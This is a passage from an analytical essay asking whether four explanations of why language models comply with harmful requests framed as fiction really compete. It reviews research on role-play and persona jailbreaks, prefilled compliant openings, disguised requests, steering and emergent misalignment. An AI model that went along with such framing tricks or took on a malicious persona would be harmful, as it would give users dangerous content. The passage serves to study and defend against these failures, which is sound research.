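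One hypothesis is that these regions store memories of songs. This would explain why the response is stronger in zebra finches that learned their song more accurately, and why young finches respond more to the song of the bird that taught them than to a new song. The other hypothesis is that the response reflects attention. This would explain why moving the loudspeaker increases the response to the same song, and why birds raised in isolation, which may find any song more interesting, respond more strongly than birds that grew up hearing song.

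Both hypotheses concern mechanism in the same cells, but both could be true, since the regions could store memories and also respond to attention. Future experiments could also show that both are false. MacDougall-Shackleton adds that Sherman himself recognised compatible explanations within the ultimate level, since a trait that is useful now may have arisen from one that was not. This is consistent with Sherman's rule if current use and evolutionary history count as separate levels, but the ZENK hypotheses are harder to separate.

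A defender of the argument could try dividing the questions more finely, so that each of the four explanations answers a different one. The coverage gap would explain which requests safety training reached, and competing objectives would explain what that training rewarded. Persona attribution would explain why the model treats the chapter differently from the plain request, and shallow refusal would explain why it continues a harmful answer once it has begun one.

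This argument is reasonable up to a point, but anyone can make its premise trivially true by writing a separate question for each explanation. In the Vienna hospital, "did fear of the priest raise the death rate?" and "did the students' hands raise the death rate?" are different questions, but the hypotheses still competed because Semmelweis was considering both as explanations of the same difference between two wards. Separate questions are evidence against competition only if they reflect what people wanted to know before they had an answer in mind.

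By that standard, the division works better for shallow refusal than for the training explanations. Someone can ask why a model carries on after a harmful opening without having any view about why it wrote the opening, and Qi and colleagues tested the continuation by supplying the opening themselves. But when people use shallow refusal to explain why fiction gets past safety training in the first place, they are answering the same question as those who point to a change of character. The coverage gap and competing objectives are usually both offered to explain what about the model's training left it open to framing. They may still both be right, as Wei and colleagues thought, even though they answer the same question.

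### Explanations that answer more than one question

The table also simplifies by giving each explanation a single place. The shallow refusal explanation covers both the finished model's probabilities and its development, since it also explains why training changed little beyond the opening. The persona selection model describes both what the network does in a conversation and how each training example changes the Assistant's character.

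The parts about development belong with the coverage gap and competing objectives. One person may think safety training failed because it contained no stories, while another thinks it failed because it taught the wrong lesson about the Assistant's character. They disagree about training, even if one of them usually talks about personas. The argument that the explanations answer different questions does not cover that disagreement.

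In biology, the boundary between development and mechanism is often unclear because, as Bergman and Beehner note, hormones and experience continue to reshape the brain in adulthood. The boundary is clearer in language models, because training changes the network's adjustable numbers and those numbers normally stay fixed while the model answers a request. A researcher can therefore usually tell whether a claim is about training or about how the trained model answers a request. But a single named explanation may include claims of both kinds.

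### Evidence from another level

Even when two explanations answer different questions, a finding about one can count against the other. MacDougall-Shackleton says that explanations at different levels "must at least be concordant", and describes a case in which they were not. In many species, animals prefer mates with more symmetrical bodies. Biologists proposed that symmetry works as a signal, because an animal that grew evenly may have genes for stable growth. This is a hypothesis about function. Experiments then showed that birds can see asymmetry in visual displays, but not differences as small as those on real bodies. Biologists had to revise the hypothesis, because birds cannot use a signal they cannot detect. Perhaps symmetry goes along with another trait that birds can see.

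Al-Shawaf argues that this is the normal way to test a hypothesis about function, since researchers cannot watch a trait evolve. One of his examples is rabies. Infected animals often become aggressive and froth at the mouth, and these symptoms could be adaptations that help the virus spread. But the host's immune response may cause them, and the virus does not occupy the brain regions that control aggression. Many victims become paralysed instead of aggressive, though they also salivate. These facts are not about function, but together they make it less likely that the aggression is an adaptation of the virus.

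Al-Shawaf also explains why such tests can mislead. Several mechanisms may serve the same function, so a researcher can be right about the function and wrong about the mechanism. A failed prediction about the mechanism therefore counts against the hypothesis about the function without refuting it.

Both points carry over to framing. Someone might claim that safety training contained no stories, so the network never learned to recognise harmful requests inside them. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the contrast between harmful and harmless stayed strong over the words of the request even when role-play overturned the refusal. If stories work the same way, this is evidence against the claim, even though it comes from inside a finished model and the claim is about training. But the finding does not count against another version of the claim, in which the network recognises the harm in a story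 but never learned to refuse because of it.

How much the finding matters depends on how often a gap would have each effect. Say, with invented numbers, that the probability of a coverage gap is 50% before anyone looks inside the network. A gap would leave the network unable to recognise harm in stories 60% of the time, and without a gap this would happen 10% of the time. The researcher then finds that the network does recognise the harm. The probability of a gap falls to

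(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If a gap in training always left the network unable to recognise the harm, finding that the network does recognise it would reduce the probability of a gap to zero. This kind of evidence can neither weaken nor support a training explanation that makes no prediction about the network.

Changing a model's training can also provide evidence about how the model works when it answers. Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful openings followed by refusals, and it became much less likely to continue a harmful answer. If the training had made no difference, we would have had reason to doubt that the weakness lay in how the model continues from its opening words, even though the experiment changed the training and measured only behaviour.

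## Where the explanations do contradict one another

Two of the explanations concern training and two concern the model in use, so each has a possible rival at its own level. Whether they contradict one another depends on how strongly each is stated. Each can be a modest claim that some factor contributes to framing vulnerability, or a strong claim that this factor is the main cause and that fixing it would be enough to remove the vulnerability.

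| Explanation | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Safety training contained too few framed requests | Broader safety data would almost remove the vulnerability, whatever the rewards |
| Competing objectives | The reward for helpfulness makes framed requests harder to refuse | Different rewards would almost remove it, and broader data would not |
| Persona attribution | A frame makes another character more likely to shape the answer | Keeping the Assistant in place would almost remove it |
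| Shallow refusal | Safety training has most effect on the opening | Training that reached the whole answer would almost remove it |

The modest claims could all be true of the same letter. Safety training may have contained few novels, and post-training may also have rewarded the model for finishing stories that users ask for. The request for a chapter may then make a swindler's voice more likely, and safety training may have little effect once the letter has begun.

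The strong claims contradict one another, but not because each implies a sufficient remedy, since more than one remedy can be sufficient. Suppose a model complies with 70% of harmful framed requests, and only because of two causes together: its safety data lack stories, and its rewards favour finishing them. Broader data alone might cut the rate to 5%, and so might different rewards alone, just as removing either the fuel or the air puts out a fire.

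The explanations contradict one another when each is said to be the main cause in the same model. If the coverage gap is the main cause, broader data should bring the rate down to about 5%, and changing the rewards while keeping the old data should leave it near 70%. If competing objectives are the main cause, the reverse should happen.

### Would broader data be enough?

Wei and colleagues thought that more data could not resolve a conflict between objectives. A clean test would add framed requests to a model's safety training without changing the rewards. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They recorded a model's answers to plain harmful requests, then trained it to give the same answers when the requests were placed in frames such as role-play. The training answers came from the model itself, so no new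 reward had to be designed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became less susceptible to jailbreaks, as the modest coverage claim predicts.

It is harder to say whether the balance between objectives stayed the same. Training improves an average over requests, so adding framed requests that the model should refuse also gives refusal more weight in that average. The model might then refuse framed requests of any kind, as Claude v1.3 refused some role-play.

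When choosing their training settings, Irpan and colleagues did consider how often the model answered harmless requests. But they treat a fictional frame as an irrelevant cue that the model should learn to ignore. This doesn't suit the swindler's chapter, where the frame changes what a good answer is. A model that ignored the frame would refuse the whole chapter instead of writing it and keeping the letter vague.

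Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, ran roughly the opposite test. They kept the training data fixed and changed the training objective. They trained one version of each model only to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For the other version, they added terms to the objective that linked the network's internal signals for harm and refusal, so that both would be active on a harmful request.

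Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 43% of the jailbreak prompts. Imitation alone cut this to 16%, and training with the link cut it to 9%. The two trained versions differed more in wrongful refusals. On a test of harmless requests that sound alarming, the original model refused 11%, the imitation version 24% and the linked version 4%. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

These results count against the strong coverage claim, because the same data led to quite different behaviour. They do not establish the strong claim for competing objectives, because Chua and colleagues did not vary the rewards for helpfulness and safety. The researchers did add a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests, which may explain some of the drop in wrongful refusals, and they ran each version in this comparison only once.

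More safety data can make some failures worse. On requests disguised as computer code, the imitation version of Llama gave harmful answers 46% of the time, up from 35% before training. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to refuse three kinds of requests written as unfinished text left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue a text coherently. The competing-objectives formula includes this tendency, so a single experiment supports the modest versions of both explanations.

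Supporters of the strong coverage claim also have to say how broad the data must be. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several disguises separately and still fail when they occur together. Ten kinds of frame already make 45 pairs, so no developer could cover every combination. The data would be enough only if what the model learned carried over to new combinations, and the comparison by Chua and colleagues suggests that this depends partly on the training method.

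### A compliant character, or text that continues as it began?

Persona attribution and shallow refusal can both explain why a model keeps complying once its response has begun that way. According to Marks and colleagues, the network infers from a compliant opening that the Assistant is probably complying, and continues accordingly. The shallow refusal account is simpler and involves no character. It holds that the network learned in pretraining that texts tend to continue as they began, and that safety training did too little to change this.

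Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this kind of continuation by inserting a short agreeable phrase at the start of a model's answer. This cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small safety-trained model. Kwon also trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations at the last word of the request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's average score was 0.975 for the requests that the model now complied with, 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused and 0.055 for harmless ones. Three other small models also lost their refusals even though their activations strongly indicated that the requests were harmful.

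Part of this result was certain in advance, because the network computes its activations for the request before it reaches the answer, so nothing inserted into the answer can change them. But the experiment also showed that the signal for harm was strong from the start and the model complied anyway. The signal still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a stronger harm signal.

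Kwon then tested where in the answer refusal fails by adding the direction for harm back into the activations. This restored refusal in 42% of cases when it covered the inserted phrase and about the first seven words after it, and covering the whole answer did no better. It restored refusal in 9% of cases when it covered only the very start of the answer, and in 6% when it covered the second half, even at double strength. These results support the modest claim that refusal is shallow, although the vulnerable stretch is longer than a single word.

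The main intervention concerned attention, which a network uses to draw on earlier words when it computes the activations for a later one. Kwon cut the links from the early words of the answer to the inserted phrase. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other words in the prompt. Cutting the links to the phrase raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. Cutting the links to the phrase from later words had almost no effect.

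Kwon repeated the intervention on base models. The table gives the percentage of answers with harmful content.

| Qwen2.5 model | No intervention | Links to the opening cut | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, safety-trained | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| 1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| 7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 |

The base models depended on the opening in much the same way as the safety-trained model. This counts against the idea that a compliant opening works mainly by switching off a mechanism that safety training installed, because the base models had no such mechanism. Kwon concludes that the opening keeps the rest of the answer compliant through the ordinary process of continuing a text.

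Safety training did make some difference to the effect of cutting the links. The safety-trained model often went back to refusing, while the base model's answer got worse. When the intervention took probability away from compliant words, about eight times as much of it went to refusal words in the safety-trained model as in the base model.

### Can persona attribution absorb this result?

Kwon's finding is hard to reconcile with one version of persona attribution, in which a compliant opening works only by displacing the Assistant that post-training created. If that version were right, base models should not depend on the opening in the same way.

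Marks and colleagues are not committed to that version. In their account, networks learn to infer characters during pretraining, so a base model should also infer from a compliant opening that the speaker is someone who complies. Cutting the links to the opening would remove the evidence for that character. Kwon's result is therefore compatible with both accounts of the continuation.

The invented numbers from the earlier example show how another test might. The careful Assistant was 49 times as likely as the swindler, and would write the letter 2% of the time, compared with 95% for the swindler. Suppose the network treats an inserted opening as the character's own words, and each character would write that opening as often as it would comply. The odds of Assistant to swindler become

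(49 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.95) ≈ 1.03

or roughly even. Now someone asks the model, later in the same conversation, whether it is wrong to cheat a pensioner. If the opening has changed the character, the swindler's opinion should appear about half the time. If only the text about the letter is continuing as it began, the model should give the Assistant's usual opinion. The two accounts differ most clearly on matters that have nothing to do with the letter.

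In another of Kwon's comparisons, an equally agreeable opening that introduced a poem led to no harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the original phrase. So an agreeable tone is not enough, and what the opening promises also matters. This slightly favors the explanation that texts continue as they began, but a supporter of persona attribution could reply that an Assistant who offers a poem is declining politely.

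Evidence from larger models counts against the purest form of the continuation account. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text expressing harmless preferences, such as a liking for one kind of video game. Models often went back to their own preference when the inserted text contradicted it, so something other than that text was shaping what followed. A stable character would explain this, and so would preferences that do not belong to any character.

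Kwon's result is limited in several ways. Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and both base models came from the same family. In the safety-trained 7B model, the same inserted phrase left 24% of refusals in place, and cutting the links reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusal. Even in the smallest model, cutting the links restored only about a quarter of the refusals. Like the tests by Qi and colleagues, the experiment addresses why a model continues the letter, but not why it begins the chapter.

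### Contradictions between levels

One version of the coverage gap explanation also claims that the network fails to recognise the harm in a framed request. Kwon used plain requests, so they do not test this claim. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested it more directly in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, and their results at first seem to support it. In most of the four older models they studied, effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the signal for harm at the end of the request.

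This seems to contradict the finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that the signal stayed strong over the words of a role-play request, but the two teams measured it in different places. Ball and colleagues measured it at the marker that ends the user's instruction, where, as they point out, other researchers had found a signal tied to the decision to refuse. They therefore repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every word of the request, and the drop was smaller in three of the four models. Part of the original drop may have reflected a failure to refuse rather than a failure to recognise harm.

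The size of the drop also did not match how well a jailbreak worked. One persona prompt succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B, although it seemed to weaken the signal less than other jailbreaks did. Ball and colleagues offer two possible reasons, both from Wei and colleagues, and neither requires the model to have missed the harm. The model may have recognised the harm without refusing because of it, which would be a coverage gap, or the aim of following instructions may have outweighed that recognition.

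The competing-objectives explanation can conflict with persona attribution in a similar way. If the model wrote the letter because it was trained to help users such as novelists, the Assistant presumably wrote it. But if the swindler had replaced the Assistant, the Assistant's helpfulness no longer determined the output. The explanations then disagree about which character wrote the letter, even though one is about rewards and the other about characters. They are compatible if training rewarded the model for staying in character, because that reward would explain why the swindler replaced the Assistant.

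Strong claims at different levels do not always conflict, however, because one remedy may work by way of another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained two models on harmful requests with compliant openings already added to the replies, using the models' normal answers as the target. After training, adding such an opening increased each model's compliance rate by 0.0%. Someone who blames missing data and someone who blames shallow refusal can both claim this as a success, since the new data taught the models to refuse after a harmful beginning. Both could be right that their remedy suffices for this failure.

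Gautam and colleagues also tested a remedy aimed at personas. A series of innocent biographical facts about a notorious person can lead a model to speak as that person. The team trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 such conversations about one historical figure, using the model's ordinary answers as targets. The model then stopped taking on the identity of any of 44 figures, 43 of whom were absent from the training. A small amount of data was enough here, presumably because the model learned something general about keeping its own identity.

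But another training method, which matched the network's internal calculations instead of its answers, also stopped the model from taking on other identities and made its behaviour worse in harmless cases. This is a problem for the strong claim of persona attribution, because keeping other characters out does not guarantee that the Assistant that remains will behave well.

### One failure or several?

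So far, the argument has assumed, perhaps wrongly, that framing vulnerability is one phenomenon with one set of causes. This assumption is convenient because explanations can only compete to be the main cause of something if there is a single thing to explain.

Chua and colleagues looked for signals of harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak, which gave the model a persona, reworded the request, or disguised it as computer code. They measured the harm signal at the last word of the request and the refusal signal at the markers that follow it, and also looked for both in the answer.

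| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

Only the persona prompt produced the pattern that Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play, in which the model recognises harm but loses the refusal signal. With the reworded requests, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present before the answer began. Either the signal was too weak to prevent compliance, or a direction that researchers have labelled "refusal" does not always make the model refuse.

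Chua and colleagues take the signals during the answer to mean that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But they found the harm direction for this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the words already written. A network could carry information about a harmful sentence without having anything that amounts to a warning.

Their attempted remedy is better evidence that the routes differ. After training that linked the two signals, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 47% to 6% on reworded requests, but only from 35% to 29% on code prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate fell from 75% to 14% and from 42% to 34%, respectively. Chua and colleagues explain that the link can only strengthen an existing signal, and the code prompts produced hardly any. If all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness, we would expect the remedy to work about equally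 well on each.

Ball and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting the effect of one kind of jailbreak from a model's activations made other kinds less likely to work, even when Wei and colleagues had classed one under competing objectives and the other under the coverage gap. For each of many kinds of jailbreak, they computed a vector by averaging the change in activations that it caused at the end of the request. They then subtracted that vector while the model handled a different kind, testing only jailbreaks that had worked without the intervention. With most of the vectors, fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks still worked. For example, the vector from a prompt that mixed harmful requests with poetry tasks left about 1% working on Vicuna 13B. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working, depending on the model.

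Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common between jailbreak methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which attempts would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate in all five models, and above 80% in three, on methods they had seen in training. On a method left out of training, they were usually less than 70% accurate and often worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that their classifiers may have missed one that the methods share.

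These findings can be reconciled. Kirch and colleagues tested whether the signs of success are the same across jailbreak methods, while Ball and colleagues tested whether pushing the model's activations in one direction can stop them all. Different methods could lead to the same final step, in which refusal fails to start. Pushing the model towards refusal at that step would then block every method, even though a classifier trained on one method would predict the success of another poorly. The shared component that Ball and colleagues found may belong to this final step, and so may do little to explain how each method reaches it.

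*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one dominant direction governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, and that several smaller ones, including one for hypothetical narrative and another for role-playing, strengthen or weaken it. So a story and an assigned role, which people usually group together as framing, may act on refusal through different parts of the network. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting such failures, includes a case study in which some families of jailbreak shared a route through the network, while reworded requests took another.

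If the routes differ, each explanation may be true of different cases. The model may recognise the harm in a role-play but fail to refuse, fail to recognise it in a reworded request, and carry on from an inserted opening because texts usually continue as they began. One patient's cough can similarly come from asthma and another's from an infection. Such explanations are compatible because they cover different cases, not because they belong to different levels.

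Calling something the main cause is then a claim about what share of cases it explains. Suppose a model wrote 100 harmful letters, recognising the harm in 60 and missing it in 40. Training it to recognise disguised requests could prevent at most 40 of the letters. A test that used only reworded requests might suggest that the training prevents every failure, while a test that used only role-play might suggest that it has no effect.

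The explanations can still compete over a particular letter. If an engineer finds a strong signal for harm in the activations that produced the swindler's chapter, a failure to recognise harm is unlikely to explain that chapter, even if such failures are common elsewhere.

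## When an explanation only renames the behaviour

Explanations can be compatible and still explain nothing. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors ask a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. Philosophers still use the phrase for a redescription that passes as an explanation. "The model complied because it is vulnerable to fiction" is also a redescription, since "vulnerable to fiction" only means that the model tends to comply when a request is framed as fiction.

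### What is wrong with the answer

The most common objection Taylor reviews in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* is that the answer is circular. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the candidate has said that opium causes sleep because it causes sleep. Joseph Glanvill, a writer of Molière's time, called such an answer "an empty dry return to the Question".

The candidate could reply that the virtue is a real property of the opium, distinct from its effects. That avoids circularity but leaves the virtue unexplained, because all anyone knows about it is that it makes people sleep. The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche complained that people could invent such powers endlessly. Fire heats, dries, hardens and softens things, so they gave it a separate power for each effect.

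The answer also lacks causal detail. A pharmacologist can add that opium contains morphine, which resembles substances the body makes and binds to receptors in the brain.

We still learn something from the candidate's answer, because he places the cause of sleep in the opium rather than in the patients' exhaustion or the darkness of the room. Similarly, "the model is vulnerable to fiction" at least places the fault in the model rather than in a broken filter.

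### In defence of powers

Many philosophers now accept explanations that look much like the candidate's. They call a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions a disposition, and some hold that the most basic properties in nature are dispositions. In one of Taylor's examples, there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium tends to chain-react and explode long before it reaches that weight, whereas it is only an accident that there is no ten-ton sphere of gold.

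A disposition also includes what would happen under conditions that may never occur. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a vase can be fragile even if it never breaks. Calling a model vulnerable to fiction is likewise a claim about how it would respond to fiction prompts that nobody has tried yet, and that claim could turn out to be false.

Taylor proposes that an explanation must report something the behaviour depends on, and that the kind of dependence must suit the context. If opium's dormitive virtue is only the pattern of people falling asleep, the pattern cannot depend on it, so citing it explains nothing. If the virtue is something more, citing it may be a respectable explanation in the wrong context, since doctors, like language model developers, usually want a mechanism they can act on.

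A disposition can also be useful as a summary if it ties different cases together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to measure this. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they calculate

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The result is positive if E makes the observations more likely to occur together than their separate probabilities would suggest.

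Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models have a general weakness for frames. These models comply 90% of the time with a harmful request in a novel, a play or a history lesson, and the others comply 10% of the time. A model chosen at random then has a 50% chance of complying with each frame, but its chance of complying with all three is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365

If each frame exploited a separate, unrelated weakness, like Malebranche's powers of fire, one for each effect, the chance that all three would succeed would be only 0.5³ = 0.125. The general weakness scores log(0.365 / 0.125), or about 1.07, and the separate weaknesses score zero. If the weakness is general, a developer who has seen a model fail with a novel could put the chance that it will also fail with a play at 82% instead of 50%.

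It is unclear whether a general weakness exists, since Kirch and colleagues found that the signs that predicted success for some jailbreak methods predicted it poorly for others. Even if one does, the summary doesn't explain what it consists of.

### Four tests

The objections and the defence suggest four questions to ask about a supposed cause:

1. Can someone identify it without looking at the behaviour? A chemist can find morphine in a powder that nobody has swallowed.
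2. Could it be present without the behaviour? A patient can have morphine in the blood and stay awake because another drug blocks the receptors.
3. Does it forbid any result? If morphine is the main cause, opium without morphine should not work nearly as well.
4. Does it predict a new case? Other substances that act on the same receptors should also make people drowsy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider falsifiability essential to any scientific explanation, and the question about forbidden results tests for it. They also value an explanation more if it predicts data that nobody had when it was devised, and if it is hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit conflicting results.

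Opium in a locked cabinet would still have the dormitive virtue, so the virtue can be present without the behaviour. But the only way to detect it is to give people opium and see whether they fall asleep, and knowing that opium has it doesn't help predict what any other substance will do.

### Testing the training explanations

If our only evidence of a coverage gap is that the model wrote the swindler's letter, saying that the request was not covered only restates that the model failed. This mistake is easy to make because the usual definition includes the failure to refuse as part of a gap. Under that definition, the model could never refuse a request that falls in a gap.

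A better version of the explanation is that safety training contained no harmful requests inside stories, and that adding some would make the model comply with such requests less often. A developer can check the first part by searching the training data. A model trained without these examples could still refuse such requests, because models refuse many requests unlike any they saw in training. The explanation would be wrong if two models that differed only in whether their training included these examples complied equally often.

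To predict new cases, researchers could rank unfamiliar frames by how much they differ from the training data and expect more compliance as the difference grows. They would have to choose how to measure the difference beforehand, because a search through enough features will always find one that makes the failures look far from the training data. Wang, Qin and colleagues met part of this standard when they assembled their own safety data without disguised requests and then tested models on such requests.

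"The helpful objective won" is just as empty an explanation if the only evidence is that the model helped. The formula for competing objectives does not prevent this, because anyone free to choose the rewards afterwards can fit any result. In the earlier example, an extra reward of 4 for helpfulness led to a 73% chance of compliance. If the model had refused instead, we could have said that the reward was only 1, which gives a 12% chance.

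The numbers therefore need another source. Developers often train with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, and they could use it to score both the chapter and a refusal before seeing which one the model writes. If the scores confirmed the invented figures, halving the extra reward for helpfulness in a new round of training should reduce compliance from 73% to 27%. If compliance didn't change, the explanation would be wrong. The conflict can also be present without the behaviour, because helpfulness favours complying with the plain request too, but safety outweighs it. To find a new case, developers could use the reward model to identify other kinds of writing where helpfulness has an unusually large advantage.

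### Testing the explanations of the model at work

The explanation "the swindler spoke" is circular if we infer the persona from the letter. We need some other sign of which persona is active. The Assistant Axis can provide one, because Lu and colleagues did not use compliance with harmful requests to define it. Researchers can measure a model's position on the axis without reading the letter.

Anthropic reports a test of this kind on 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. The models either refused or discussed the topic safely, which suggests that the intervention did more than make them refuse.

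The version of persona attribution that passes the tests holds that a frame moves the model's activations away from the Assistant, and that this movement makes compliance more likely. The movement can occur without harm, as when a model plays a friendly pirate. The explanation would be doubtful if models usually wrote the complete letter while their activations stayed at the Assistant's end. It also predicts that the model will express the swindler's opinions on subjects unrelated to the letter.

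Results from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, show why such predictions are needed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow training, such as training on insecure code. Strengthening single features related to concepts such as deception made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and the opposite intervention brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Even so, training on human writing with the relevant meaning was not enough to cause the problem, because the structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of a model, also mattered.

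Some disagreements about personas make no difference to these predictions. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: the model has the persona's mental states, it simulates the persona, or it generates a fictional character. The paper argues that the third view explains the same data with fewer assumptions. If all three explain the same data, choosing between them would not change what we should expect the model to write.

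Shallow refusal is a different case because it comes with a precise measurement, the divergence between the base and aligned models. But it compares only the probabilities of outputs, so it describes the behaviour in finer detail without explaining it. Similarly, a graph of how drowsy patients become in each minute after taking opium could be accurate and useful, but it would not identify what in the opium makes them drowsy.

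The curve does better on the other tests. A model's refusal can be shallow without this ever showing, if nobody gets the model past the opening. Qi and colleagues also used the idea to predict that supplying more of a harmful answer would weaken refusal and that training on later positions would help, and both predictions could have failed. Like the general weakness for frames, the curve is a useful summary.

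A version that also identifies the cause separately from the behaviour would claim that refusal is shallow because training hardly ever corrected the model after a harmful opening. Developers could count these corrections in the training record without testing the model. They could then predict that a model corrected often in the first 100 words and never afterwards would be weakest after that point.

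### Odd sums and meaningless strings

The persona selection model faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it is meant to explain much of what AI assistants do. Marks and colleagues accept that it would be evidence against the model if an assistant behaved in ways extremely unlike real people, fictional characters or other personas. They then discuss several cases that seem to fit this description.

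Models with advanced mathematical abilities sometimes make elementary mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does but answered that it doesn't, then corrected itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network, like an actor with contradictory stage directions, was combining two incompatible ideas about the Assistant: that it knows arithmetic, and that it answers "no" to easy yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

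In other cases, researchers use automated search to find nearly meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see how such a string could suggest a more compliant character. Marks and colleagues think the string exploits a fault in the network, which still simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk.

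Marks and colleagues use the example of a character who says water boils at 50°C to explain why such cases need not count against the theory. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. The author would have stopped trying to portray the character only if the number had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think the models' strange mistakes are more like the author's ignorance than the coded message.

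### The case that this shields the theory

If the persona theory counts humanlike behaviour as good simulation of a character and any other behaviour as bad simulation, it is hard to see what could refute it. Allowing for bad simulation also weakens the support that the theory gets from humanlike mistakes. Suppose a mistake has a 95% chance of being one a person might make under a strict version of the theory, and a 50% chance under a rival theory. A single odd mistake then favours the rival by 10 to 1, and a humanlike mistake favours the persona theory by 1.9 to 1. If supporters allow for bad simulation by lowering the 95% to 55%, an odd mistake favours the rival by only 1.1 to 1, but a humanlike mistake also favours the persona theory by only 1.1 to 1.

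In the online discussion of the theory, one commenter argued that supporters could have explained the opposite of most of the evidence just as well. For example, if training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The commenter wanted predictions supporters had made before anyone knew the results.

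One of the three authors replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness, and that the theory predicts only that malice becomes more common than before. Suppose one character in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious characters write such code 50% of the time while others do so 5% of the time. One example of the code raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%. The prediction would be correct even though the model would still behave well in 99% of cases.

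This reply means that a result could count against the theory, but only if supporters establish beforehand that malicious people are more likely to write such code. The author also conceded part of the objection by granting that finding no increase in malice would not have been strong evidence against the theory. The commenter admitted that another result was harder to explain away, in which models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the 19th century.

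*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model also does not predict how coherent a persona created by fine-tuning will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they filled in questionnaires in character, and argues that such training can weaken a model's ability to tell personas apart. As it stands, the persona selection model could accommodate either a coherent villain or an indistinct mix of characters, so neither result would give it much support.

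Even successful predictions may be weak evidence. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of both base and post-trained models, and called this "precisely PSM's prediction". But any theory in which networks learn about emotions from human text would predict the same result.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* raises a similar doubt about evidence that networks represent the Assistant in the same way as other characters. If a man came to believe that he was Jesus, his brain would probably still use much the same representations, so similar representations do not show that the Assistant is just another role. The essay also describes a thought experiment in which a model is told that it is John F. Kennedy and then trained on a lot of programming. It predicts that the model would probably stop believing it was a president in the 1960s, because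 that belief would not fit what it can do. A supporter of persona selection could claim the same result, since writing computer programs is itself evidence against being Kennedy, so this may be a weaker test than it seems of whether any character could take the Assistant's place.

### The case that it is a reasonable limit

Marks and colleagues never claimed that their theory explains everything, and it doesn't have to. An example from a critical essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, suggests a sensible limit to what it should cover. In the example, a model reasons by producing an answer, writing "wait", producing another and choosing the best. The essay argues that the mechanism for this has nothing to do with personas, although a persona may influence which answers the model considers and which it chooses. A theory of personas could be right about that influence without explaining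 the mechanism.

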